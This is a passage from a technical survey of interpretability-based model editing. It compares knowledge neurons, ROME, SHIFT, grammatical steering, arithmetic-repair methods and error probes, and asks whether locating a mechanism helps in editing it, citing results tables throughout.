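- Reliability: the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit.
- Generality: it also gives the new answer to other prompts that the edit should cover, such as paraphrases.
- Locality: its answers to all other prompts stay the same.

With facts, it is hard to say which prompts an edit should cover. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, "Canada's capital is" should also end in "Rome", but it is unclear whether Rome should still be in Italy. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an example in which an edit changes a man's university from Trinity College to Harvard. The model should then say he studied in Boston instead of Dublin. Edited models got such consequences right about 50% of the time, compared with about 90% for paraphrases.

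With grammar, the experimenter has less to decide about what an edit should change. If an edit is supposed to make a model choose "is" after plural subjects, it should do so after every plural subject, while singular subjects keep "is" and the tense and topic stay the same. Minimal pairs provide many tests of both the intended change and what should stay the same, and nobody has to work out the consequences by hand. The experimenter still has to say whether the edit targets one noun or the whole rule.

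### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a handful of MLP neurons express each fact. They tested BERT on fill-in-the-blank prompts. For "The capital of Ireland is ___", their method works as follows:

1. Score every MLP neuron at the blank with integrated gradients, starting from zero. If the neuron's activation is a, its score is a · (1/20) Σₖ ∂P(Dublin)/∂a, with the gradient taken at (k/20)a, for k = 1, …, 20.
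2. Keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score.
3. Repeat this for other wordings of the same fact, and keep only neurons that at least about 70% of the wordings share. Adjust this percentage until two to five neurons remain on average.
4. To change the answer, edit each remaining neuron's output vector. Subtract the embedding of "Dublin" and add eight times the embedding of the new city.

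Setting the neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. The weight edit in step 4 made the new answer BERT's first choice in 34.4% of cases, while the same edit to random neurons never did.

### Rank-one model editing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), which changes one weight matrix in one MLP. They chose the layer with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer produced the fact, then restored one hidden state at a time.

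Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. At that token, MLP outputs mattered much more than attention outputs, so Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve the fact there. (*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) later found discrepancies between tracing results and the success of edits.)

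ROME treats the MLP's second matrix, W, as a memory that turns a "key" k, the activations of the layer's neurons, into a "value" Wk, the vector that the MLP adds to the stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes three steps:

1. Average the neurons' activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over texts with different openings. This gives the key k\*.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value v\* that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.
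3. Change the matrix so that k\* now produces v\*:

W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C records how strongly each pair of neurons is active together in a sample of Wikipedia text. Of all the matrices that turn k\* into v\*, this one disturbs the output for the other keys the least.

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with other methods on 7,500 false facts. They counted an edit as reliable if the new answer became more probable than the old one. They measured generality on paraphrases, and locality on similar subjects for which the old answer is correct:

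| Method, GPT-2 XL | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Restricted fine-tuning improved either generality or locality but worsened the other. Knowledge-neuron edits barely changed the model's answers. ROME did well on all three measures, but Meng and colleagues acknowledge that each edit works in only one direction. Changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the reversed sentence, for example, takes two edits.

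### Two number neurons in BERT

Niu and colleagues applied both methods to grammar. Their main test for knowledge neurons was determiner-noun agreement, as in "Carl cures those horses" rather than "Carl cures that horses". BERT can use the noun to choose the determiner because it reads in both directions. They put each of 283 determiner-noun pairs into 1,000 sentences and searched for neurons using Dai and colleagues' method.

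Neuron 1094 in layer 9 came up for every pair with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Neuron 2096 in layer 10 came up only for singular pairs, in 93% of those with "this" and 75% of those with "that" (an appendix gives 88% and 81%). Niu and colleagues left out a third neuron that was about as common among singular pairs, because it also came up for a few pairs with "these" and suppressing it did not affect singular words selectively.

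They then set each number neuron to zero and measured the change in probability of 24 words that can precede a noun. Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of every plural modifier, including "two", "both" and "several", and raised that of most singular ones. The neuron's effect therefore extends well beyond the four determiners used in the search. Suppressing the singular neuron had a weaker, roughly opposite effect.

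Suppressing the plural neuron also affected words that grammar does not restrict to plural nouns. It clearly lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually precedes plural nouns but can also precede other nouns, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not a grammatical rule.

Despite these shifts, BERT rarely changed its choice. Suppression overturned 5.2% of its choices on the main set of pairs, where its accuracy had been 100%, and 2.0% to 2.7% on three related sets with irregular nouns or added adjectives. Knowledge-neuron edits are unreliable for facts too, with success rates between 1.66% and 47.86% in an evaluation that Niu and colleagues cite.

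### From "the authors" to "the pilots"

Niu and colleagues also used ROME to make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The edit worked and carried over to "The authors near the dancers", but not to "The pilots near the dancers", which the model still continued with "are". They report sample completions for this but no success rate.

When editing facts, ROME succeeded in 96% to 100% of the tests but did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms. After an edit made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

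The result for "the pilots" follows largely from ROME's formula. If k is the key for "pilots", the edit changes the MLP's output there by

r (v\* − Wk\*), where r = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

For "authors", r is 1. For other nouns, C⁻¹ gives less weight to neurons that are often active in ordinary text. Suppose two neurons are active at "authors". One responds to any plural noun and is active on a tenth of all tokens, while the other responds to writers and is active on one token in a thousand. Only the plural neuron is active at "pilots". If the two neurons are otherwise unrelated, r is about 0.01, so "pilots" receives only 1% of the change. The formula therefore puts almost none of the edit on the plural neuron, which is the one needed to edit the whole rule.

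Under the tests that Meng and colleagues designed for facts, an edit has good locality if it leaves similar subjects unchanged. The edit to "the authors" succeeds if the aim is to change one noun, but it fails on generality if the aim is to change agreement, and repeating it for every plural noun is not practical. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, edited facts in Llama 2 7B one after another and tested its general abilities. Most methods did little harm in the first 20 edits, but ROME caused significant damage as edits accumulated, and knowledge-neuron edits did so within fewer than ten edits. After 10,000 edits with ROME or two similar methods, the models they tested produced only empty strings or random characters.

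### Patterns of tokens or stored knowledge

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. They argue that these patterns often look like grammatical categories but don't match them exactly, and that the final decision depends on the rest of the model. They also suggest that models handle facts and grammar with the same mechanism, because the search found similar numbers of neurons for both, mostly in BERT's top layers. That evidence is weak, since the search adjusts its threshold until only a few neurons remain.

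People who think models store grammar in a small, identifiable place can answer most of the other evidence. Suppressing a plural neuron removes a signal for "those" without adding one for "that", so it is a poor test of whether the neuron's information can change the choice. In pythia-1b, for example, setting Yao and colleagues' whole agreement circuit to its average did not reverse the model's preference, but replacing its values with those from the partner sentence did. One neuron may also be too small a part of the mechanism. Niu and colleagues found weaker effects in LLaMA-2 than in GPT-2 and suggest that each neuron matters less in a larger model.

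The result for "scattered" counts against a neuron dedicated to the agreement rule, but not against a neuron for grammatical number. BERT predicts which words are likely, not just which are grammatical. If it loses the information that the noun is plural, every word that is more common before plural nouns should become less probable, even if no rule requires a plural after it.

These answers do not change the fact that neither suppressing a number neuron nor rewriting one noun's key changed how the model applied the rule in general. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against single neurons and ROME edits as a way to control grammar, but only weak evidence against a compact mechanism that includes attention. Niu and colleagues call for studying entire circuits.

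### Removing features that should not matter

Marks and colleagues took a different approach with a procedure called SHIFT, which removes unwanted information instead of writing in a new answer. They tested it on a classifier that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. They trained the classifier, based on the 70-million-parameter Pythia, only on male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the right label perfectly. SHIFT has four steps:

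1. Find the sparse feature circuit behind the classifier's answers.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

The circuit had 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, such as features that promote words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A classifier that ignores gender should predict it no better than chance, or 50%:

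| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
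| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Male nurses and female professors serve as minimal pairs here because they separate profession, which should affect the classifier's output, from gender, which should not. The change carried over to these groups even though the classifier had never trained on them, whereas the edit to "the authors" did not generalize in this way. Choosing features by human judgement also worked at least as well as choosing them using gender labels.

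However, removing a signal is easier than replacing it, and SHIFT did not have to make the model produce a particular new output. The locality scores cover only the profession task. Gender is also easy for people to recognise when they inspect features. The poor result for neurons may partly reflect the definition of "neuron" that Arora and colleagues criticise.

### Steering grammar in larger models

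Recent work on steering generalizes more widely than the edits Niu and colleagues tested, and does so in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and the multilingual model Aya 23 8B. Many features for number, gender and tense were active across languages, and one feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

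They then had a model translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they clamped one feature, for example to turn singular into plural, and used a separate probe to check the result. Clamping one feature often made the change, though not for every concept, and the results from probes for the other grammatical concepts rarely changed. The researchers had to tune the clamped values for each concept and language, often beyond their natural range, and some outputs became nonsense.

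Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, steered tense (past, present or future) and aspect (such as "drives" against "is driving") over whole sentences. They added a learned direction to the residual stream at every generation step and counted a success if a probe detected the intended form and the sentence was neither missing a verb nor highly repetitive:

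| Steered property, free sentences | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 94% | 96% |
| Aspect | 66% | 51% |

When the prompt instead asked the model to repeat a sentence or change its tense or aspect, success rates ranged from 18% to 73%. All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Klerings and colleagues tried many layers and strengths and reported the best combination for each task.

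The main weakness was locality, which the success rates do not measure. Asked for a random sentence, Llama wrote that the sun was shining. When steered towards the present tense, it wrote about a 25-year-old student instead, although "The sun is shining" would have kept the content. In a small set of examples, the timing of the intervention made a large difference. When Llama had to repeat "It is snowing", steering only the token before the verb produced "It was snowing", while steering every token produced a sentence that began "It was a day". Steering every token would be the easiest intervention to make permanent, by adding a constant to the weights, but it changed the content.

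## Repairing arithmetic errors by changing selected components

When ROME edits a model to place the Space Needle in Paris, the experimenter knows the new answer and wants it in every sentence about the Space Needle's location. The edit should leave similar subjects unchanged. A repair to addition, however, is useful only if similar sums improve too, each with its own answer. If a model completes "347 + 231 =" with 568, an edit could replace 568 with 578, but the model might still get 357 + 231 wrong, and there are a million ordered pairs of operands from 0 to 999.

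A repair therefore has to improve accuracy on sums that nobody used to make it. If e is the model's error rate, f the share of its errors that the repair fixes and b the share of its right answers that the repair breaks, the change in accuracy is

gain = e · f − (1 − e) · b

If a model gets 90% of sums right, an edit that fixes half its errors adds 5 percentage points to its accuracy, but breaking 6% of the right answers takes away 5.4. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), an edit that fixed sign errors in a Mistral model broke 79 of 107 answers that had been right.

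Researchers also don't know which internal values to write into the model. Naganna and colleagues corrected addition errors by copying activations from a run in which the model had already found the answer. In practice, no such run is available, so researchers have to strengthen or retrain parts of the model that seem to help, or remove parts that seem to get in the way.

### Training only the important heads

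Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, used restricted fine-tuning on two LLaMA 2 models. Their method has four steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts, one with a calculation ("42 plus 34 is equal to") and one without ("42 nothing 34 is equal to").
2. Run the first prompt, but give one attention head its output from the second. Keep all other heads at their original values.
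3. Rank the heads by how much this lowers the logit of the right answer.
4. Train the model on mathematics problems, updating only the top 32 heads.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, fewer than 5% of the 1,024 heads lowered the logit by more than 5%, and most of these were in layers 12 to 17. They attended mainly to the operands or the operator. Setting the top heads to their averages cut accuracy by around 70%, while doing the same to random heads changed it by no more than about 2%. Ablating the top heads also lowered accuracy from 34.7% to 11.8% on SVAMP, a set of word problems outside the templates used to find them.

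For the fine-tuning test, Zhang and colleagues trained on the combined training data of four sets of word problems and compared their method with updating every parameter:

| LLaMA 2 7B | Original | All parameters trained | 32 heads trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 14.6% | 24.6% | 27.4% |
| AddSub (word problems) | 30.5% | 53.7% | 50.6% |
| SingleEq (word problems) | 65.4% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
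| SVAMP (word problems) | 34.7% | 50.3% | 55.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 46.0% | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| CSQA (question answering) | 59.8% | 54.0% | 59.6% |

Training only the 32 heads, about 1% of the parameters, improved mathematics by a similar amount to full fine-tuning, without the loss of general ability. The 13-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. But full fine-tuning used the same training settings, which may not suit it. It also changed about a hundred times as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing these particular heads and how much from changing fewer parameters. Training 32 randomly chosen heads would be a better control.

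It is also unclear whether the model got better at calculating. All four benchmarks are word problems, in which a model must identify the numbers and operation before calculating. Training eight heads raised GSM8K accuracy to 25.4%, and training 64 did no better than training 32. Training the three most important MLPs along with the 32 heads raised GSM8K accuracy by only another 0.6 points and lowered the MMLU score to 45.2%. If later MLPs compute the sum, as the patching experiments suggest, most of the gain came without changing the components that do the calculation. The trained heads may instead have become better at picking out the right numbers and operation.

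### Weights that matter for mathematics and little else

Individual weights are a much finer unit than heads. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, looked for weights that matter for mathematics but not for other tasks, using a method they call MathNeuro. It needs only forward passes. The score of the weight W that connects input j to neuron i is

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the overall size of input j across the tokens of a prompt. A small weight can score highly if its input is large. The method adds up the scores over a sample of GSM8K problems and keeps the top K% of weights in each layer. It does the same for a sample of other text, either reading-comprehension questions (RACE) or MMLU, and removes from the first set every weight that is also in the second.

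Christ and colleagues pruned the remaining weights, permanently setting them to zero, in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. This destroyed the models' performance on GSM8K but hurt RACE and MMLU scores only about as much as pruning the same number of random weights. Without the filter, pruning the top weights for mathematics destroyed the other abilities as well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the filtered set was less than 2% of all weights, spread evenly over the layers. Two separate samples of 100 or more problems gave sets that overlapped by about 95%. Pruning also damaged performance on three other mathematics benchmarks.

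Some weights are therefore much more important for mathematics than for the other tasks tested, but they may not be specific to arithmetic. GSM8K requires the model to write out its working, which became incoherent after pruning. A model that can no longer set out a solution fails the test even if it can still add.

To repair errors, Christ and colleagues multiplied the same weights by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Performance rose by 4% to 17% on GSM8K and by 5% to 35% on MATH, a set of harder problems, with no clear loss on RACE or MMLU. Scaling still helped, though sometimes less, when they used only one mathematics problem and one other text to find the weights.

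The evidence for the repair is weaker than the evidence from pruning. Scaling random weights also helped some models, though not consistently. Christ and colleagues tested on 200 GSM8K questions and reported the best result from eight values of K, so the smallest gains may be partly due to chance. The score also doesn't measure whether a weight pushes the model towards the right answer or away from it, so scaling up every weight that is large and active on mathematics problems will strengthen both kinds.

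### Sound mechanisms and faulty ones

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) try to strengthen only the helpful components. They propose that a model often has components that would give the right answer, which they call sound mechanisms, but that less reliable components, or faulty mechanisms, outweigh them.

Rai and colleagues' main evidence comes from closing brackets in computer code. After "print(str(str(123", for example, a model has to write three closing brackets, which form a single token. In CodeLlama 7B, one attention head by itself was almost always right, more often than the whole model, which averaged 96%. GPT-2 XL got every case with three or four brackets wrong, but its accuracy on them rose to almost 100% when the researchers increased the output of ten well-chosen heads.

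They then applied the method, RASteer, to sums, differences, products and quotients with operands from 0 to 500:

1. Multiply a head's output by the unembedding matrix, which gives the head's own score for every token.
2. Count the head as promoting the right answer if that answer's score is at least half the head's highest score.
3. Rank heads by recall, the share of 750 training problems on which they promote the right answer.
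4. Multiply the outputs of the top 30 heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2, chosen on separate problems.

Accuracy on new problems changed as follows:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 17.5% → 17.5% | 19.7% → 23.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 25.4% → 31.7% | 0% → 2.5% | 14.4% → 34.7% | 19.9% → 34.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.3% → 84.3% | 87.9% → 88.0% | 74.1% → 80.1% | 78.2% → 79.9% |

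The largest gain was 20.25 points, for multiplication in Pythia, but almost two-thirds of the products were still wrong. Gains for addition ranged from 0 to about 6 points.

The pattern is consistent with faulty mechanisms outweighing sound ones. Amplification should do nothing for a model that has no sound mechanism, and GPT-2 XL may have none for addition. The idea also fits Nikankin and colleagues' finding that heuristic neurons promoted the right answer slightly less strongly on sums that Llama 3 got wrong.

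For arithmetic, however, the ranking is a poor test of whether a head works correctly. Recall does not fall when a head promotes wrong answers, so a head that gave every number the same high score would have perfect recall. Amplifying a head also changes the input of every later MLP, so the improvement could come from those MLPs rather than from the head's direct effect on the answer. Since scaling random weights sometimes helped in Christ and colleagues' experiments, a comparison with 30 random heads would help here too.

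In the bracket experiments, Rai and colleagues also ranked heads by activation patching, but amplifying the top heads from that list did not help small models. Some of those heads process information at earlier token positions and cannot affect the output directly. When the researchers amplified five such heads in GPT-2 Medium along with ten helpful ones, accuracy fell from almost 100% to 4%. A component can be necessary for a task and still reduce accuracy when its output is doubled, because later components depend on receiving that output at its usual size.

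### Bible verses and the size of 9.11

Another way to repair an error is to switch off the components that cause it. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, gave an example in 2024 on the page introducing Monitor, its tool for inspecting neurons. When asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, Llama 3.1 8B chose 9.11. Transluce found that neurons linked to Bible verses and dates contributed to this answer. When it switched them off, the model chose 9.8.

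The explanation is plausible, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 11 September comes after 8 September. Neurons that respond to the numbers as verses or dates would push the model towards 9.11, regardless of the decimal values. This is also a clear case of the interference that Rai and colleagues describe, though Transluce removed the faulty components instead of amplifying the sound ones.

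A right answer to this question does not show that the model has been repaired, just as a single corrected sum does not. The intervention could have made the model better at comparing decimals, or only made it prefer numbers with fewer digits. Pairs such as 9.11 and 9.28 can help distinguish these possibilities. 9.28 comes after 9.11 whether they are read as verses, dates or decimals, so removing the neurons should leave the right answer in place. Comparing 9.8 with 9.75 and 9.2 with 9.75 is also useful, because a preference for fewer digits gives the right answer for the first pair but the wrong one for the second.

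### Training at the token where a solution goes wrong

Most errors on word problems occur within a written solution of many tokens, so a researcher has to locate the error in both the text and the model. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) does both for four models from the Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 families, using GSM-Symbolic, a dataset of 100 word-problem templates with 50 versions of each.

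They began by collecting a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. One came from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token, and the other from random sampling. They then looked for the pivotal token, the one that sends the solution off course, in two ways:

- The prefix method takes the first token at which the two solutions differ.
- The branching method feeds the model a growing part of the sampled solution and lets it finish greedily each time. The pivotal token is the first one that changes the final answer from right to wrong, or from wrong to right.

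In one problem, a class has 67 pupils, of whom 38 are girls. The right and wrong solutions first differ in whether a comma or a full stop follows "girls", but the model still reaches the right answer after the full stop. So the branching method moves on to "6 girls were absent, but", where the right solution continues with "the" and the wrong one with "no". These become the desired and undesired tokens in a training example, and the text before them becomes the shared beginning.

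To find the components that favour the desired token, Prakash and colleagues gave each one a mask value m between 0 and 1. The components were MLP neurons and the query, key and value parts of attention heads. (A head uses its queries and keys to decide where to attend, and its values to decide what to copy.) The mask changes a component's output h to

h_new = (1 + m)h

so a component with m = 1 has twice its normal output. Training adjusts the mask, and not yet the weights, to minimise

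loss = −(logit of desired token − logit of undesired token) + λ Σ m

The last term penalises every component the mask selects, so a larger λ leaves fewer selected. The researchers then trained the weights of the selected components for up to 50 steps to increase the same logit difference, and kept the version that did best on separate validation problems.

They also ran the procedure without the mask, so that training could change any component, and compared both versions with LoRA. LoRA is a common form of economical fine-tuning that adds the product of two small trainable matrices to each weight matrix. With the branching method, the gains in percentage points were:

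| Model | Accuracy before | Components selected | Gain with mask | Gain without mask | Gain with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.7% | 0.17% | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.1% | 1.59% | 11.4 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 74.2% | 0.44% | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.9% | 0.25% | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.7 |

The procedure improved all four models, but locating components contributed little to the improvement. Training without the mask that selects components did better in five of eight comparisons across the two methods of finding the pivotal token, mostly by about a point or less. With the prefix method, Gemma 2 2B gained 9.1 points without the mask and 2.9 with it. How the token was found made a more consistent difference. The branching method beat the prefix method in all four models, both with and without the mask.

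A mask might still be worthwhile if it protected other abilities. With the branching method, it made no clear difference. Scores on tests of general knowledge and truthfulness changed by between −0.6 and +2.0 points with or without it. The result that most favors the mask is for Gemma 2 9B with the prefix method, where training without it lowered the score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, by 4.0 points, and training with it lowered the score by 0.4.

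The percentages also understate the size of the changes, because a whole query head and a single neuron each count as one component. In Gemma 2 2B, the mask selected about 180 of the 208 query heads. These and the selected key and value heads contain roughly 7% of the model's weights, although the mask covers only 1.59% of its components.

LoRA did better on two of the four models, but the comparison is hard to interpret because Prakash and colleagues trained LoRA on the ordinary training problems, not on the pairs of tokens. LoRA was also sensitive to the learning rate, the size of each training step. In OLMo 2 7B, five of the eight rates they tried made the model worse, and one lowered its accuracy to 44.2%.

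These gains should not count as repairs to arithmetic. Prakash and colleagues read the models' wrong solutions and found that most errors were logical, such as failing to take a piece of information from the question. The choice between "the" and "no" also involves no calculation. The test problems came from the same 100 templates as the training problems, with other details filled in, so the results show that the improvement carries over to new versions of familiar problems, but not that the models have a better general procedure.

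### Detecting an error before the model writes it

A model's activations can also show that it is about to get a sum wrong. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* tested this on three-digit additions in Gemma 2 2B, which makes most of its mistakes in the first digit of the answer. At the equals sign, one probe predicts the digit the model is about to write, and another predicts the correct digit. If the two digits differ, the model is probably about to make a mistake. Several detectors of this kind, including a single small network trained directly on right and wrong cases, were more than 90% accurate on a test set in which half the answers were wrong.

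Probes could read the operands' digits from layer 5 with 88% to 100% accuracy, but they could read the right answer only from much later layers. This suggests that the second probe relies on computation the model has already done, rather than adding the operands itself. The study cautiously interprets the activations as containing partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the probe refines and the model does not fully use.

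Without any further training, the detectors were about 85% accurate on the steps of written solutions to GSM8K problems that need only addition. The researchers used one detector to trigger a second attempt. Out of 685 steps, it flagged 178 that were wrong and 22 that were right. After each flagged step, the software added a short message, such as a remark that the step looked suspicious, and the model redid the sum. With the best messages, the model corrected 21 of the 178 errors and left all 22 right answers unchanged. When told that the step was definitely wrong, it corrected only 16 and made one right answer wrong.

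About half the steps in this sample were wrong. In a model that makes few errors, most of the answers the detector flags would be right. For example, if 20 of 1,000 sums are wrong and the detector is 90% accurate on both right and wrong sums, it flags 18 wrong answers and 98 right ones. Leaving right answers unchanged would then matter more than it did in this test.

Detection worked better than correction, since the model repeated its wrong answer or gave another wrong one in almost nine out of ten flagged errors. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) suggests that this happens because the vectors from the failed attempt stay in the model's memory of the text and continue to influence attention, and because high-confidence errors are hard to correct with a weak prompt. The study instead tries steering with a probe, on sums of three ten-digit numbers in two Qwen3 models and a Gemma 3 model. It adds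 the probe's direction for the intended class to the activations, which changes the vectors directly instead of giving the model another sentence to read. If only the right answer matters, software could pass a flagged sum to a calculator, which would correct the error whenever the model had written down the right operands.

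## Whether locating a mechanism helps in changing it

Researchers often decide where to change a model by first finding where it produces the behaviour. Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layer by causal tracing, and Zhang and colleagues patched attention heads to decide which ones to train. The case for working this way has three premises:

1. Causal tests show where a model produces a behaviour.
2. Changing the model at that place changes the behaviour.
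3. Changing it there works better, or does less damage, than changing another place.

The agreement circuit in pythia-1b is good evidence for the first two, because swapping the values of one head and 18 neurons reverses the model's choice of verb. But to show that the place they changed was special, researchers also need to try equally carefully to make the change somewhere else. When Prakash and colleagues made such a comparison on word problems, training without the mask did about as well as training with it.

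### Whether the located place is the best place to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues made the comparison for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the first strong challenge to the argument. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to write a false answer into one layer at a time. For each fact and layer they calculated two scores, where P is the model's probability for an answer:

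tracing effect = (P(true), noised subject with layer restored − P(true), noised subject) / (P(true), original prompt − P(true), noised subject)

edit success = (P(false) after edit − P(false) before) / (1 − P(false) before)

If an edit works best where the model stores the fact, edit success should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

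These percentages are less striking than they look, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to predict. However, tracing also did not help predict whether an edit would carry over to paraphrases or damage similar facts.

Writing in a false answer is also quite unlike tracing, which restores a true one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems:

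- Tracing reversal: make the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noised.
- Fact erasure: make the true answer less probable.
- Fact amplification: make the true answer more probable.
- Fact forcing: make the model give the true answer even when the subject is noised, as tracing does.

Across these problems and four editing methods, the tracing effect explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation than the choice of layer did. The link was clearest for fact forcing, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

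Their explanation is that a transformer builds up information about a subject over many layers, so an edit to one layer can override what the others add. They did not test this. They still see some use in tracing, because it drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

### Whether the tracing was at fault

They acknowledge that they traced and edited only MLP layers, but results for attention heads do not support the argument either. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads. They used probes to pick the 16 heads whose activations best separated truthful from untruthful answers. Adding a simple steering vector to these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

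The advantage, which looks like strong evidence for the location, vanished when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Random heads then often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to fine-tuning that was not restricted to particular heads. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, five gave an equally good result, and none of the five had scored well on the probes. Probes are not causal tests, so heads located causally might still do better. But comparing a selected location with a random one can mislead if the edit suits one better than the other.

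A more successful reply is that tracing measures the wrong thing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) divides the recall of a fact into two steps. When a model names an athlete's sport, MLPs first add the sport to the vector at the athlete's name, and later components extract it and format it as an answer. Methods that measure only effects on the output tend to select the later components. Editing those can change the answer to one prompt while leaving the sport in the vector, where other components can still extract it.

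The researchers compared the two locations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B by teaching the models a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They trained the same number of parameters in each version. For the lookup version, they chose the MLP layers where a probe's accuracy at reading the sport rose fastest. Only the lookup edits carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they beat the alternatives by more than 40%. The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes. When tested on the other half, models edited at traced locations recovered up to 63% of the old answers, and models edited at the lookup layers recovered about 20%.

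Tracing restricted to MLPs also did badly, as did training random MLPs or all of them, so choosing MLPs alone did not explain the benefit. The benefit also depended on the task. When the researchers edited the model to associate every player of one sport with golf instead, most locations worked about equally well.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, removed the uncertainty about location by choosing which weights could store the information. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented people's personal details. Training on each group of people could change only a random 5% of the eligible weights, assigned to that group. They then used three existing methods to try to remove the information about some of these people. They scored each method by the chance that it singled out a weight holding the information over one that did not, so guessing would score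 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method scored 0.515.

A simple method that was given the right weights removed the addresses, preserved the other people's details and led to the least leakage after further training. For phone and licence numbers, it was no more resistant to such leakage than the best existing method. This is good evidence that an accurate location can help when one exists. However, ordinary training does not confine facts to separate weights, so the result may not carry over to models trained in the usual way. Boglioni and colleagues cite *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that when unlearning succeeds, the reason is not that it targeted the parameters picked out by current methods.

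The link between tracing and editing can also vary between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a wider range of layers. Two other causal methods agreed with tracing in both models, so a fault specific to tracing cannot explain the difference.

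### Sign errors in mathematics

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal et al., 2026) is more relevant to arithmetic than studies of facts are. It examines solutions that go wrong at a single plus or minus sign. In one 4 × 4 determinant, Qwen 2.5 72B calculated every product correctly but wrote a minus instead of a plus before the third term. The term contributed 120 instead of −120, so the model answered 323 instead of 83.

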